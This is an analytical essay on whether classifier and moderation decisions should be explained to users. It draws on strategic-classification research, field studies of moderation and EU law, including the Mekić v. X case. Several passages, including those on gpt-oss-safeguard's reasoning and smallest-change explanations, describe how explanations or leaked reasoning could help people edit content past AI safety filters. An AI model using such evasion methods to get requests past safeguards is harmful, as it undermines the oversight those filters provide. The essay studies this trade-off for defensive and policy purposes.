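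How often users trigger these filters depends heavily on what they are doing. The average is under 5% of sessions, but the system card reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, triggered a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 succeeded on 84.3% of attempts, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. Some of the tasks may involve security work the filters are meant to catch, so 20.9% isn't a false-positive rate, but none of the attempts came from an attacker.

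Anthropic later narrowed the biology safeguards so that Fable 5 could help healthcare professionals with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. The company plans to serve researchers in these fields by vetting them individually, because they may ask the same questions as an attacker.

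### Classifiers that write out their reasoning

Anthropic's explanations are stock sentences, but a language model that acts as a classifier can write a new explanation for each decision. OpenAI's policy-reading model, gpt-oss-safeguard, reasons through the case in writing before it answers. The developer can ask for the answer in several forms, such as a bare 0 or 1, the number of the rule that the content broke, or the rule with a short rationale. These correspond to the board-game forum's options of a bare block, a reason code or a written rationale.

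The classifier's rationale is separate from the raw reasoning that precedes it. According to OpenAI's notes on the model, the raw reasoning is intended not for general users but for developers and safety specialists, who can use it to find out why a policy produces bad decisions. OpenAI built the classifier on its gpt-oss models, and in the documentation for those models it also advised developers to filter or summarise raw reasoning before showing it to users, because it can contain invented or harmful statements.

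That advice concerns the quality of the text, but raw reasoning could also help evaders. If the model is checking the forum member's offer of a spare game, its reasoning might include that the word "free" suggests a gift, that the collection time suggests a sale, and that the post would have been allowed without the collection time. This last point is a smallest-change explanation, even though nobody asked for one. A short rationale can reveal the same detail if the developer asks the model to be specific. An instruction to cite only the rule would prevent this.

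A written rationale can also mislead an honest reader, because the reasons a model gives for its decision may not be what produced it. The member might delete the collection time, as the rationale suggests, and find the post blocked again. A smallest-change explanation avoids this problem if the operator checks that the altered post passes the classifier before recommending the change. A developer could test the advice in a written rationale the same way, but would then give every reader, including the dealer, an edit known to work.

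## Whether people comply or evade when they are told why

An edit that gets a post published helps the dealer as much as the member with the spare game. Whether either of them makes it depends on how much they want to publish and how much of their message they would lose. Research on such choices, called strategic classification, assumes that people learn what they can about a classifier and change what they submit to it when they would gain more than they lose.

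*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. Once parents know the school does this, they can buy books nobody reads, and the number becomes a poor predictor.

### Setting a threshold that allows for editing

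The model is a game in which the operator publishes a classifier and each person then either leaves their input alone or changes it at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so changing a rejected input to get it accepted makes sense only if the cost is less than 2. The operator wants each decision to be correct for the person's original input.

Suppose the forum's advertising score matches its rules perfectly, so that posts scoring 60 or more break them and no others do. Editing a post to lower its score makes it say less of what its author wanted to say, so authors will remove at most 20 points to get published. If the forum announces that it blocks posts from 60 upwards, authors whose prohibited posts score less than 80 will edit them and get through. Hardt and colleagues solve this by choosing a stricter threshold that allows for the editing, which here is 40.

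| Original score | Allowed by the rules? | If the forum blocks from 60 | If the forum blocks from 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | Published | Published |
| 50 | Yes | Published | Published after editing |
| 70 | No | Published after editing | Blocked |
| 90 | No | Blocked | Blocked |

With the threshold at 40, the forum makes the right decision on every post even though everyone knows the rule. But honest authors whose posts score between 40 and 60 now have to edit them. If they don't know that, or don't bother, their posts become false positives.

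The solution also works only if publication is worth the same amount of editing to everyone. If the dealer were willing to edit a listing enough to lower its score by 60 points, one that scored 90 could still get below 40. To keep out every prohibited listing from such a dealer, the forum would have to set the threshold at zero, which would block every post. No single threshold can deal with both ordinary members and people who will edit far more to get published.

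Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site, half of which were spam. They assumed that removing a link was ten times as hard for a spammer as changing the number of words. They then simulated the spammers' edits, deliberately giving their algorithm inaccurate estimates of how hard each change was. The algorithm still did better than a standard classifier once spammers edited even a little. Because the spammers' behaviour was assumed, the experiment can't show how real spammers respond to a published rule.

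In the paper, the researchers argue that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from decisions. But they allow that secrecy may be necessary for good accuracy on some problems.

### Improvement and gaming

The school and the forum in these examples treat every change as an attempt to fool them, but a dealer who gives something away instead of selling it has done what the forum wanted.

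*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses cause and effect to distinguish improvement from gaming. In its example, a software company favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who respond by contributing more will improve. If good engineers merely tend to contribute, the extra contributions will raise applicants' scores without raising their skill, and the applicants are gaming the classifier.

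The paper measures the improvement that a classifier f encourages as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

where Y is the quality the operator cares about and E is the average over everyone. If the result is positive, the classifier encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. An average like this can hide a lot of gaming. Suppose the forum explains 100 blocked listings to their authors, and 30 authors give the item away, 50 delete the collection time and still sell it, and 20 do nothing. The share of posts that follow the rules rises from 0 to 30%, so the explanations count as encouraging improvement, although more authors gamed the classifier than complied.

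Oddly, the definition also counts some corrections of false positives as gaming. The member with the spare game changes the classifier's decision by deleting "on Saturday". Because the post was already permitted, this counts as gaming, even though it corrects the forum's mistake. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the labels usually reflect the operator's point of view, and cite an argument by Burrell and others that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise some control over a decision rule.

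They prove that designing a classifier to encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause the desired quality, because anyone who could reliably solve the design problem could use the solutions to discover the causes. A classifier can still sometimes encourage improvement using features that are only symptoms of that quality. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but an exam encourages learning if studying is easier than cheating. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) adds that, because causes are hard to work out, operators must make some assumptions about them. Some earlier methods learned about causes by experimenting on the people being scored, or by comparing how they responded to different published rules, but these methods predicted quantities, not allow-or-block decisions.

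Genuine changes are easier to verify in content moderation than in hiring, because a moderator can read an edited post and judge whether it still breaks the rules, while an employer can't see an applicant's skill directly. This review takes staff time, and the operator can't leave it to the same classifier, which labels both successful evasions and genuine corrections as permitted.

### When hiding the rule backfires

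A forum with the stricter threshold of 40 depends on honest authors to edit their posts. If it keeps the threshold secret, many won't know they need to.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) models a firm that accounts for gaming when it chooses a rule, then hides the rule. People estimate the rule from the outcomes of others. The paper defines the price of opacity as the firm's error when the rule is secret minus its error when the rule is public. If the price is positive, the firm would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

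In this model, everyone whose outcome secrecy changes would have passed under a public rule and now fails. Some of them didn't deserve to pass, so failing them corrects a mistake, but others did, so failing them is a new mistake. Suppose the firm misjudges 5% of people when its rule is public, and secrecy changes the outcome for 12%. At most 5% can be corrected mistakes, so at least 7% are new ones, and the error rate rises by 2 percentage points or more. In general, secrecy increases the error rate whenever it changes the outcome for more than twice as many people as the firm misjudges under a public rule.

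Even a good estimate of the rule may not help people much. In a simulation with one feature, the price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when people had seen only a few examples, and it levelled off at about 30 points even though their estimates were by then almost exactly right. People who change their features aim for where they think the threshold is, so those who place it slightly too low fall just short and waste their effort.

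Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. They simulated applicants who could change details such as the amount requested. Keeping the lender's rule secret added about 9 percentage points of error when each applicant had seen few examples, and about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With few examples, secrecy caused the lender to refuse roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved under a public rule. Applicants with few connections had the least to learn from. One simulated applicant would have got a loan if she had left her details alone, but she changed them because the lender had refused nearly everyone she knew, and it refused her too.

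These results assume that the firm tightens its rule, expecting people to respond to it perfectly, and then hides it. Ghalme and colleagues show that in other cases hiding the rule can reduce error. A classifier trained on ordinary labelled examples doesn't account for editing. If the forum kept its threshold at 60, where the score matches the rules, only prohibited posts would need edits to pass, so secrecy could only reduce error.

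The people in the model also act only once, using what they have learned from others. On a real forum, the dealer can keep trying until a post gets through, so secrecy may hinder the dealer less than it does in the model.

### Telling people part of the rule

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies operators who can reveal partial information about their rule. People start with shared beliefs about which rules the operator might be using. The operator can truthfully rule some of them out, as a lender does by announcing that it ignores collateral. People then make a change if the increase in their chance of acceptance is worth more to them than the effort or money it takes.

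A case adapted from one of their proofs shows how partial disclosure can work better than either silence or full disclosure. Suppose publication is worth 30 points of editing instead of 20, so the forum's threshold of 40 is no longer strict enough if everyone knows it. Posts that score 60 or more still break the rules. Members think there is a 50% chance that the threshold is 40, and a 25% chance for each of two much stricter rules that no edit could satisfy. The forum can say nothing, announce that it doesn't use one of the stricter rules, or reveal the threshold.

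| What the forum reveals | Chance that members give to the true rule | Editing worth doing | Posts that get through | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | Up to 15 points | Below 55 | Blocks permitted posts from 55 to 60 |
| That one stricter rule isn't in use | 2/3 | Up to 20 points | Below 60 | None |
| The threshold | 1 | Up to 30 points | Below 70 | Publishes prohibited posts from 60 to 70 |

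The partial announcement makes editing worthwhile for every author of a permitted post, but leaves enough doubt to discourage authors whose posts need more editing.

Another of the paper's examples is less encouraging. Full disclosure gives 55% accuracy, while telling applicants only that the threshold is one of two values gives 100%. But the applicants already believed it was one of those two, so they learn nothing from the announcement. Accuracy reaches 100% because they wrongly think the lower value is nine times as likely as the higher one. Unqualified applicants aim for the lower value and fail, while qualified applicants are close enough to aim for the higher one. An operator using this approach would depend on a mistaken belief that applicants might later correct.

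Cohen and colleagues also proved that a classifier wrongly rejects the fewest qualified people under full disclosure, and that it wrongly accepts no more unqualified people under no disclosure than under full disclosure. In moderation, these errors are blocking permitted posts and missing prohibited ones. The proof covers classifiers that compare a single score with a threshold at least as strict as the true standard. No single disclosure policy always minimises wrongful acceptances, and in some cases full disclosure eliminates them.

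An operator can also tell people what to do without describing the rule. In *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), as Cohen and colleagues describe it, the operator recommends to each person an action that is in that person's interest. This is closer to a smallest-change explanation, except that the operator can choose to recommend changes it wants people to make.

An operator can choose the best partial disclosure only if people all hold the same beliefs about which rule is in use and the operator knows those beliefs. Even then, the calculation can be intractable unless the beliefs have a simple form, such as every candidate rule being equally likely. Repeated attempts are a bigger problem. On the forum, a dealer whose edited post gets through knows that neither of the stricter rules is in use. The dealer can then act as if the forum had disclosed everything, while members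 who post once remain unsure. A forum that gives a reason code instead of a score therefore can't expect this model's perfect result from people who keep trying.

### Advice that leads to the boundary

Helping people to change a classifier's decision, known as recourse, can also make the classifier less accurate. In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024) compared expected errors with and without recourse. They found many plausible cases in which recourse increased expected errors, because it moved people into regions where the right decision was less certain.

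Suppose a bank rejects 100 applicants, 10 of whom would have repaid a loan, so it makes 10 mistakes. It then tells them all how to reach its decision boundary, where about half of applicants repay, and approves everyone who follows the advice. If all 100 do so and become as reliable as other applicants at the boundary, 50 will default. If their changes are only cosmetic, 90 will default. The bank makes more mistakes even when the improvement is real, although 40 more people can now repay a loan.

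The same calculation can favour advice when most rejections are wrong, which is likely when a filter is sensitive and misuse is rare. Suppose a filter blocks 100 posts, 90 of which break no rules. If every user makes cosmetic edits and gets through, the filter goes from 90 wrongful blocks to 10 missed violations. The advice still does more harm than good if the operator considers one missed violation worse than nine wrongful blocks, as it would when guarding against catastrophic misuse.

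Fokkema and colleagues' result is compatible with the case for partial disclosure. Cohen and colleagues let the operator choose what to reveal in order to reduce error, whereas ordinary recourse gives every rejected person a route to acceptance.

### What people did after a removal

According to earlier research that Blackwell reviews, many people learn of a platform's rule only when they break it, often by accident. An explanation could teach the rule to those who have no wish to evade it.

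Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied explanations for post removals in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. In their regression models, users who received explanations had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. Many of the explanations described the community's norms, so they were closer to quoting a policy than to describing what a classifier had learned.

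The study was observational, and moderators may be more likely to explain removals to people who seem willing to learn. The outcome is also ambiguous, because people could have fewer posts removed either by understanding the rules or by learning to hide violations from the moderators. Miller and colleagues' distinction depends on whether the later posts followed the rules, but removal counts record only what the moderators decided.

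Evidence from Facebook is consistent with the Reddit study. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, describe a study in which Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West compared two automated responses to comments that might break the rules. Users became less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed a comment and notified them, but the researchers found no significant effect when Facebook filtered a comment from view without notice. Grüning and Katsaros think the notice explains the difference. It may, but removal is also a harsher penalty. Facebook also chose the response using a score for how likely the comment was to break the rules, so the removed comments may have been worse.

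### Two trials on Nextdoor

Grüning and Katsaros ran two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. The platform hid offensive content from half of the members, while the other half saw everything as usual.

| | 2022 trial | 2023–24 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100,000 in the US | 100,000 English-language users in the US, Canada, the UK and Australia |
| Hidden content | Comments that a member had reported and Nextdoor's model had also flagged | Posts and comments that scored at least 0.70 for toxicity on Google's Perspective classifier |
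| Main period after enrolment | 30 days | 60 days |
| Reduction in offensive views | 12% (comments) | 95% (posts) |
| Detected change in posting | None | None |

The first filter had a small effect because it couldn't hide a comment until someone had reported it, and by then many people had read it. The second scored content almost as soon as members posted it. Neither trial found a significant change in how often members visited, how much they read or posted, or how much offensive content they wrote. The only other significant effect was in the second trial, where the average toxicity of the comments members saw fell slightly more in the filtered group (4.8%) than in the unfiltered group (2.6%).

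Grüning and Katsaros argue that the second trial rules out a weak intervention as the reason for the first trial's result, but their figures make this less certain. In the second trial, members without the filter saw an average of 0.085 offensive posts each in 60 days, or about one for every twelve members. The second filter prevented about 0.08 views of offensive posts and 0.17 views of offensive comments per member. The first filter prevented about 0.28 views of offensive comments per member in half the time. The two trials defined offensive content differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but it isn't clear that members in the second trial experienced a bigger change.

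Offensive writing was also so rare that the trials could detect only a large change in it. The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. For offensive comments in the second trial, that is about 0.001 comments per member. The average member wrote only 0.002, so a fall of a third could have gone unnoticed.

The trials have a more basic limitation as evidence about explanations. Members of the filtered group saw fewer offensive posts by other people, but the filter treated their own posts the same as everyone else's. The results therefore concern whether people write less offensive content when they see less of it, not how they respond when a platform hides their posts, with or without telling them.

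Grüning and Katsaros expect that filtering a post and informing its author would reduce offensive content, and they note that EU law increasingly requires such notice. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly, but they cite two studies in which people received information before posting. In a large randomised trial on Twitter, people prompted to reconsider an offensive reply sent fewer such replies, both at the time and later. On Nextdoor, a single screen of guidelines reduced the number of comments that members reported for review. Of the two, only the Twitter prompt reveals how a classifier judged a particular draft, and authors see that it was flagged as offensive while they can still reword it.

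### Evasion after a ban

Many Reddit communities use AutoModerator, a program that acts on posts according to rules that moderators write, such as lists of forbidden words. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) interviewed 16 moderators about it in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*. Moderators kept their rules private because they expected people to word their posts to avoid triggering them. The interviews are good evidence of why moderators chose secrecy, but they don't measure how much evasion it prevented.

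Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) observed evasion directly in a study of Instagram communities that promoted eating disorders. Instagram had blocked searches for some of these communities' hashtags and attached warnings to others. In 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, members adopted misspelt versions of the restricted tags, which became more elaborate over time. Participation and support were 15% to 30% higher in communities that used the variants, and the content there expressed more self-harm. This doesn't show that the restrictions caused these differences, because the most committed members may have been the most likely to adopt new spellings.

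A more detailed explanation would have told these people little that they couldn't work out themselves. They could tell that a tag was blocked when a search for it returned nothing, and a new spelling is an obvious thing to try against a list of exact words. They also had a reason to share what they learned, because a hashtag is useful only if other people know to look for it.

A filter that judges meaning would recognise many misspellings, so an explanation would help evaders more. The Instagram study can't show how much more, because everyone faced the same restrictions and nobody received a detailed explanation that might have helped.

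### Averages and determined evaders

The Reddit and Facebook studies suggest that telling people about a removal improves their later behavior on average. But explanations could have this effect and still help a small number of people cause more harm.

Suppose a platform removes posts by 10,000 people, of whom 100 are determined evaders. Without explanations, each ordinary user publishes an average of 0.2 further violations in the next month, and each evader publishes an average of five. With explanations, the average falls to 0.15 for ordinary users and rises to eight for evaders.

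| | People | Violations without explanations | Violations with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 9,900 | 1,980 | 1,485 |
| Determined evaders | 100 | 500 | 800 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,480 | 2,285 |

The total falls by 8% even though the evaders get 60% more through. For a forum dealing with careless advertising, that could be a good result. But if an evader's violation does more than 1.65 times as much harm as an ordinary user's, the explanations increase total harm. A study that counted only later removals would be even more misleading, because it would leave out every violation the moderators missed.

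The figures are invented, and the evaders' gain might be much smaller. They may gain nothing if the reply only quotes a public policy. Most of the Reddit explanations may have been safe for this reason, so the study is not evidence that it would be equally safe to highlight words or show the smallest change that would alter the classifier's decision.

None of these field studies involved an AI safety filter. A social network can often tolerate a few missed insults, and can still remove them after publication. Someone seeking dangerous instructions from an AI model may need only one answer, which the operator can't take back. Even a few more successful evasions would therefore outweigh a small improvement in the average user's behaviour.

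A trial could measure both effects by randomly varying what blocked users see and having human reviewers judge whether those users' next submissions follow the rules. It would need a large sample and separate results for the most persistent users. If one blocked user in a hundred were a determined evader, a trial with 100,000 blocked users would include only about 1,000 evaders, divided among all the kinds of reply being compared.

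## Legal duties to give reasons

Operators can't always block content without telling the user or giving a reason. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires reasons for most moderation decisions, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to learn how some automated decisions about them were made. Neither law requires an operator to reveal what edit would have got a post published, but the GDPR comes closer to requiring this. A long Dutch lawsuit against X, formerly Twitter, has tested both laws.

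### What a statement of reasons must contain

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to hosting services, which store information that their users provide. The Act exempts small companies from many of its rules for online platforms, but not from Article 17. The board-game forum has to comply if it offers its service in the EU.

The duty applies when a service restricts content because it believes the content is illegal or breaks its terms. Restrictions include removing or demoting a post, stopping payments for it and suspending its author's account. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, also include shadow banning, where a service hides someone's content without telling them. Saying nothing, the least revealing of the forum's eight possible replies, is therefore usually unlawful.

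The user must receive the statement by the time the restriction takes effect. If the forum mistook the member's free game for a sale, it could meet each requirement as follows.

| Required information | What the forum might write |
|---|---|
| The measure, and where relevant its territory and duration | "We have permanently removed your post in all countries." |
| The facts relied on, and where relevant whether someone reported the post | "You offered a board game to other members. Nobody reported the post." |
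| Any use of automated means | "Software detected the post and decided to remove it." |
| The rule or law, and why the content breaks it | "Our rules forbid sales. We took your post to be an offer of goods for sale." |
| Ways to challenge the decision | "You can complain to us here, or go to court." |

The member can now reply that the game was free. The dealer would learn little beyond the fact that software caught the listing.

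Article 17 has few exceptions. The service doesn't have to give a statement of reasons if it doesn't know the user's electronic contact details, or if a court or other authority has ordered it to act against illegal content. It also doesn't have to give one for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which the recitals describe as content that people spread by deliberately manipulating the service, for example with bots or fake accounts.

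That last exception is worded narrowly but could cover most of a large platform's moderation actions. Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025), in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, an expert opinion for the appeal in the Dutch case, added up X's own figures for the Netherlands from October 2024 to March 2025. X took 4,532,028 actions under its terms of service and 1,506 on legal grounds. Of the actions under its terms, 4,415,694 were automated actions against "platform manipulation and spam". If the exception covered all of those, X would owe reasons for only about 118,000 actions, or 2.6% of the total. Some probably fall outside it, because it covers only commercial content and people also manipulate platforms for political ends.

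A dealer who posts listings under a string of false names may well fall under the exception to the duty to give reasons. But a forum that withholds reasons from everyone its classifier flags as a spammer will break the law each time the classifier is wrong.

### Whether the reasons must describe the classifier

Article 17 requires a "clear and specific" statement, as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances, that lets the user challenge the decision effectively. It doesn't mention scores, thresholds or the features that triggered a classifier. The required explanation connects the content to the rule it supposedly broke, so on the most natural reading the forum can comply without disclosing that "on Saturday" was decisive.

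The duty arguably extends to disclosing the features that the software detected, because the statement must give the facts and circumstances that the service relied on, and software that decides alone relies on those features. This argument is strongest for a simple filter that restricts every post containing a certain word, since naming the word may be the best way to explain the decision. It is weaker for a classifier that combines thousands of features, because its decisions have no such simple basis and a list of the features would hardly help anyone write an appeal.

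Studies of actual statements have mostly used a public database to which all but the smallest online platforms must send anonymised copies. In *Automated Transparency* (2024), Kaushal and colleagues analysed 131 million entries from November 2023 and concluded that compliance remained problematic, partly because the database's structure gave platforms wide discretion over what to disclose. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million entries from eight social media platforms and found that a remarkable share were inconsistent, with X's the worst. Because the entries are standardised, they are better evidence of how platforms report decisions than of how much a user can learn from the message about a particular post.

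### The GDPR and the judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. For those decisions, Article 15 also entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved and the expected consequences.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what a company must tell someone about an automated decision, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment of her credit. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. As Irion and colleagues summarise the judgment, a general description of the algorithm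 doesn't satisfy this duty. The company doesn't have to disclose the mathematical formula, which most people couldn't understand.

The Court added that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to the smallest-change explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed for loans, but the Court presented it as one acceptable form of explanation and did not require the company to find the smallest change. A platform could therefore explain a decision about a post in some other way. If it followed the Court's suggestion literally, it would tell the dealer how changing the text of the post could have changed the decision, which would give the dealer an edit to try.

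A company that objects to an explanation because of trade secrets has to give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests in the particular case. National law can't exempt all trade secrets from disclosure. Irion and colleagues infer that a court should first check whether the information is a trade secret. Under EU law, a trade secret must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be subject to reasonable efforts to keep it so. Irion and colleagues also report that companies often invoke trade secrets against requests for access or explanations, but that courts in EU countries seldom accept the argument.

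Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the judgment in August 2025 and saw no reason why an adequate explanation of a credit score must reveal the general formula behind it. However, Otto and colleagues proved that, for linear models, one exact smallest-change explanation can reveal the whole decision boundary. The court's view is compatible with this proof only if the explanation is less exact, as an explanation for a layperson normally would be.

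### A hidden restriction on X

On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić, a legal researcher in Amsterdam, criticized on X an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. His post linked to a news article and contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's detection system flagged the post and restricted his account, so he and his posts temporarily stopped appearing in searches. X didn't tell him, and he found out only when other users said they couldn't find him.

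Mekić asked X on 13 October for all the data it held about him related to the restriction, and two days later he widened the request to cover the logic of any automated decision. On 16 October X reviewed the post, found that the restriction was a mistake and lifted it, again without telling him. In mid-November it referred him to its privacy policy. X explained in a separate email that it had automated mechanisms for posts that "may be associated with" child sexual exploitation, but it did not confirm that they had affected his. X did not identify the post that had caused the restriction until its lawyers sent a letter on 12 January 2024, after he had gone to court.

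This false positive harmed Mekić more than a rejected post would have. An author who knows that a post was rejected can rewrite it, but Mekić didn't know that there was anything to correct.

### The two rulings of July 2024

In the first of Mekić's two cases, Amsterdam's district court ruled on 4 July 2024 that X had breached the GDPR (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). X argued that its decisions weren't automated because people had set the detection system's parameters. The court replied that the test was whether a person took part in the particular decision, and nobody had done so until the review.

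Mekić also had a right to an explanation only if the restriction affected him significantly. The court found that it did, because he used the account to promote himself professionally and the restriction reduced his reach. It added that being linked to child abuse could have serious consequences for him if X reported him to the American organisation that collects such reports, though it accepted that nobody had shown that X did so.

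X had said at the hearing that a full answer would reveal trade secrets, and that Mekić would publish them. The court held that X had barely substantiated this and couldn't rely on a general appeal to secrecy. It noted that Mekić had never asked for the algorithm and had no right to it under an access request. But X had to give him information that would help him contest the decision, such as the factors the system had taken into account. X also had to disclose any reputation scores and labels attached to his account, and his records in Guano, an internal system that logs every action X takes on an account. The court gave X one month to comply, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay.

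Mekić also wanted to know whether X had put him on a blacklist, but he lost on that point because the court found that suspicion and press reports weren't enough to show that such a list existed.

The next day, Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024) decided his small claim under the Digital Services Act and held that X had broken Article 17. According to *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024), X's first two replies were too vague to reveal the exact reasons for the restriction. X also had to pay him $1.87 for the days it had failed to provide his paid subscription.

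X objected that the duty to give reasons was disproportionate. Leerssen (2024) reports in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that the judge rejected this because Article 17 contains no general exception on that ground. An operator in the EU therefore can't withhold a statement of reasons just because statements are expensive or a few readers will misuse them. Those arguments can still affect how much detail is reasonable, since Article 17 requires only as much precision as the circumstances allow.

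The two rulings differed on what X still had to explain. In the Digital Services Act case, the judge refused to order a further statement because X had by then explained the restriction. In its January letter, X had quoted the post and linked it to the policy on child sexual exploitation, but had not named the word that triggered the system. In the GDPR case, the court found the same letter late and incomplete, and ordered X to disclose the factors behind the decision. The court had described the system as one that selects posts by particular words, so these factors could hardly be anything but words.

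The judge was deciding whether anything remained to be ordered after X had lifted the restriction, so the ruling does not establish that the letter would have satisfied Article 17 if X had sent it on the first day. Still, the comparison suggests that an access request can reveal more about a classifier than the statement of reasons does, at least when the decision is serious enough to qualify for an explanation.

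### The penalties and the appeal

Mekić had the order served on X on 14 August 2024. X supplied some information that month on condition that he sign a non-disclosure agreement, but he refused. X then asked the district court to lift or reduce the penalties, arguing that it had done everything it could. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions* reports that on 26 March 2025 the court upheld the penalties, finding that X had been able to comply and had chosen to provide only limited information. The court also refused Mekić's request to increase them, since he had told X that he wouldn't collect the money for the time being.

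X later released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out. By the time the appeal ended, Mekić had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026. It had read the notes in full, as the EU Court's judgment in Dun & Bradstreet allows, and considered X's objections to each part. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes the outcome.

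| What X wanted to withhold | Outcome | The court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for sensitive content | Disclose | X gave no concrete sign that showing them to this user would help anyone get round its systems |
| Advertising labels | Disclose | They showed a level of reliability and left the system's logic untouched |
| Spam-filter labels | Disclose | They were few and partly out of date, and X had not made a concrete risk plausible |
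| Account-security data | Disclose | They differed little from what the user already knew |
| Technical data | Disclose | X offered only generalities |
| Exact times of automated actions | Give the day only | The speed of X's reactions could help people who run bots |
| Names of employees | Withhold | They were other people's personal data, and the user didn't want them |

MLex's summary says that the user should have full access, which overlooks the last two rows. For anyone who designs a classifier's replies, the most interesting part of the judgment is the exception for times. The court accepted that timing can reveal useful information about a system, as Majidi and colleagues found with commercial AI services. Its remedy, giving the date without the time, took almost nothing from the user, who could check the lawfulness of X's actions just as well from the date.

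The court rejected X's argument that disclosure helps evaders because X made it only in general terms, not because the court rejected the idea itself. It wanted to know what this particular user could do with the particular item. ICTRecht advises companies to record the concrete risk for every passage they withhold. An operator who can explain how a specific threshold or score would help someone get content past the filter should have a stronger case for withholding it than X had for its labels.

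The judgment's reach is uncertain. In June, the Dutch state secretary for justice told parliament that the judgment applied Article 15 to particular facts and offered no new interpretation (van Bruggen, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*). She did accept that companies can rely on the grounds for refusal only in exceptional circumstances. Mekić, a specialist in the subject, needed two and a half years to obtain the judgment, longer than most people whose posts disappear would persist.

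### Would disclosure have helped evaders?

At the appeal hearing in September 2025, X warned that people with bad intentions could combine Guano data with the posts concerned to work out which words its systems detect. Even if Mekić did not do this, others could then demand their own records.

Irion and colleagues replied that an evader could learn little from his records. Guano logs the results of moderation, not the logic behind them, and nobody would be surprised that X watches for the term "child pornography". They thought future requests also carried little risk, because X can ask for proof of identity when in doubt and can refuse some requests from people it suspects of systematic violations. Modern detection methods are complex and change often, so reconstructing them would take large-scale, repeated analysis. Users can already learn much of this information by checking whether their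 posts are visible, or from the statements that Article 17 requires.

The argument from complexity is weaker than it looks, because someone can get a message past a classifier without reconstructing it. Users also can't always observe what the log contains. They can't see a label that hasn't yet led to a restriction, and a spammer who was shown one could learn which of several accounts to abandon.

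A better reason for doubting X's scenario is that access requests are slow. A company normally has a month to answer one, so a dealer who needed fifty answers, one after another, would wait more than four years, by which time the system would have changed. The same dealer could submit fifty listings in an afternoon and get a statement of reasons for each one that was blocked. Reasons sent automatically with every block are therefore the greater risk. The Article 17 statement limits that risk mainly because it can name the policy that was broken without giving further detail.

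The opinion concedes that the risk of evasion grows as people ask for more detail about how a decision was made. It contrasts Mekić's request with one from a customer of the online bank Bunq, who wanted meaningful insight into the logic behind a blocked account. According to the opinion, requests like the customer's call for a more careful look at the system's weaknesses.

They also point out that if a company can refuse disclosure because its filter is easy to evade, it has a reason to build fragile filters. They argue that the GDPR's duty to design systems with data protection in mind instead requires filters robust enough that revealing a few parameters does no great harm. This may be too much to ask of a keyword list, since anyone who knows the forbidden word can avoid it. But it sensibly makes the operator responsible, because only the operator can replace the list with something more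 robust.

Leerssen, one of the opinion's three authors, had taken a similar position on Article 17 in 2024. He granted that reasons could in theory help spammers and cybercriminals, but considered such concerns "mostly theoretical and non-urgent", mainly because platforms were seriously failing to comply and excessive transparency seemed a distant prospect. This argument depends on the current level of disclosure, so it would weaken as platforms began to comply. It includes no estimate of how much evasion would follow if they did.

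Techdirt, an American technology site, argues the opposite, that telling trolls about a restriction defeats its purpose. Trolls who don't know their posts are hidden may keep posting from the same account, but once notified they can open a new one. This objection applies to even the vaguest statement of reasons, because it still reveals the restriction.

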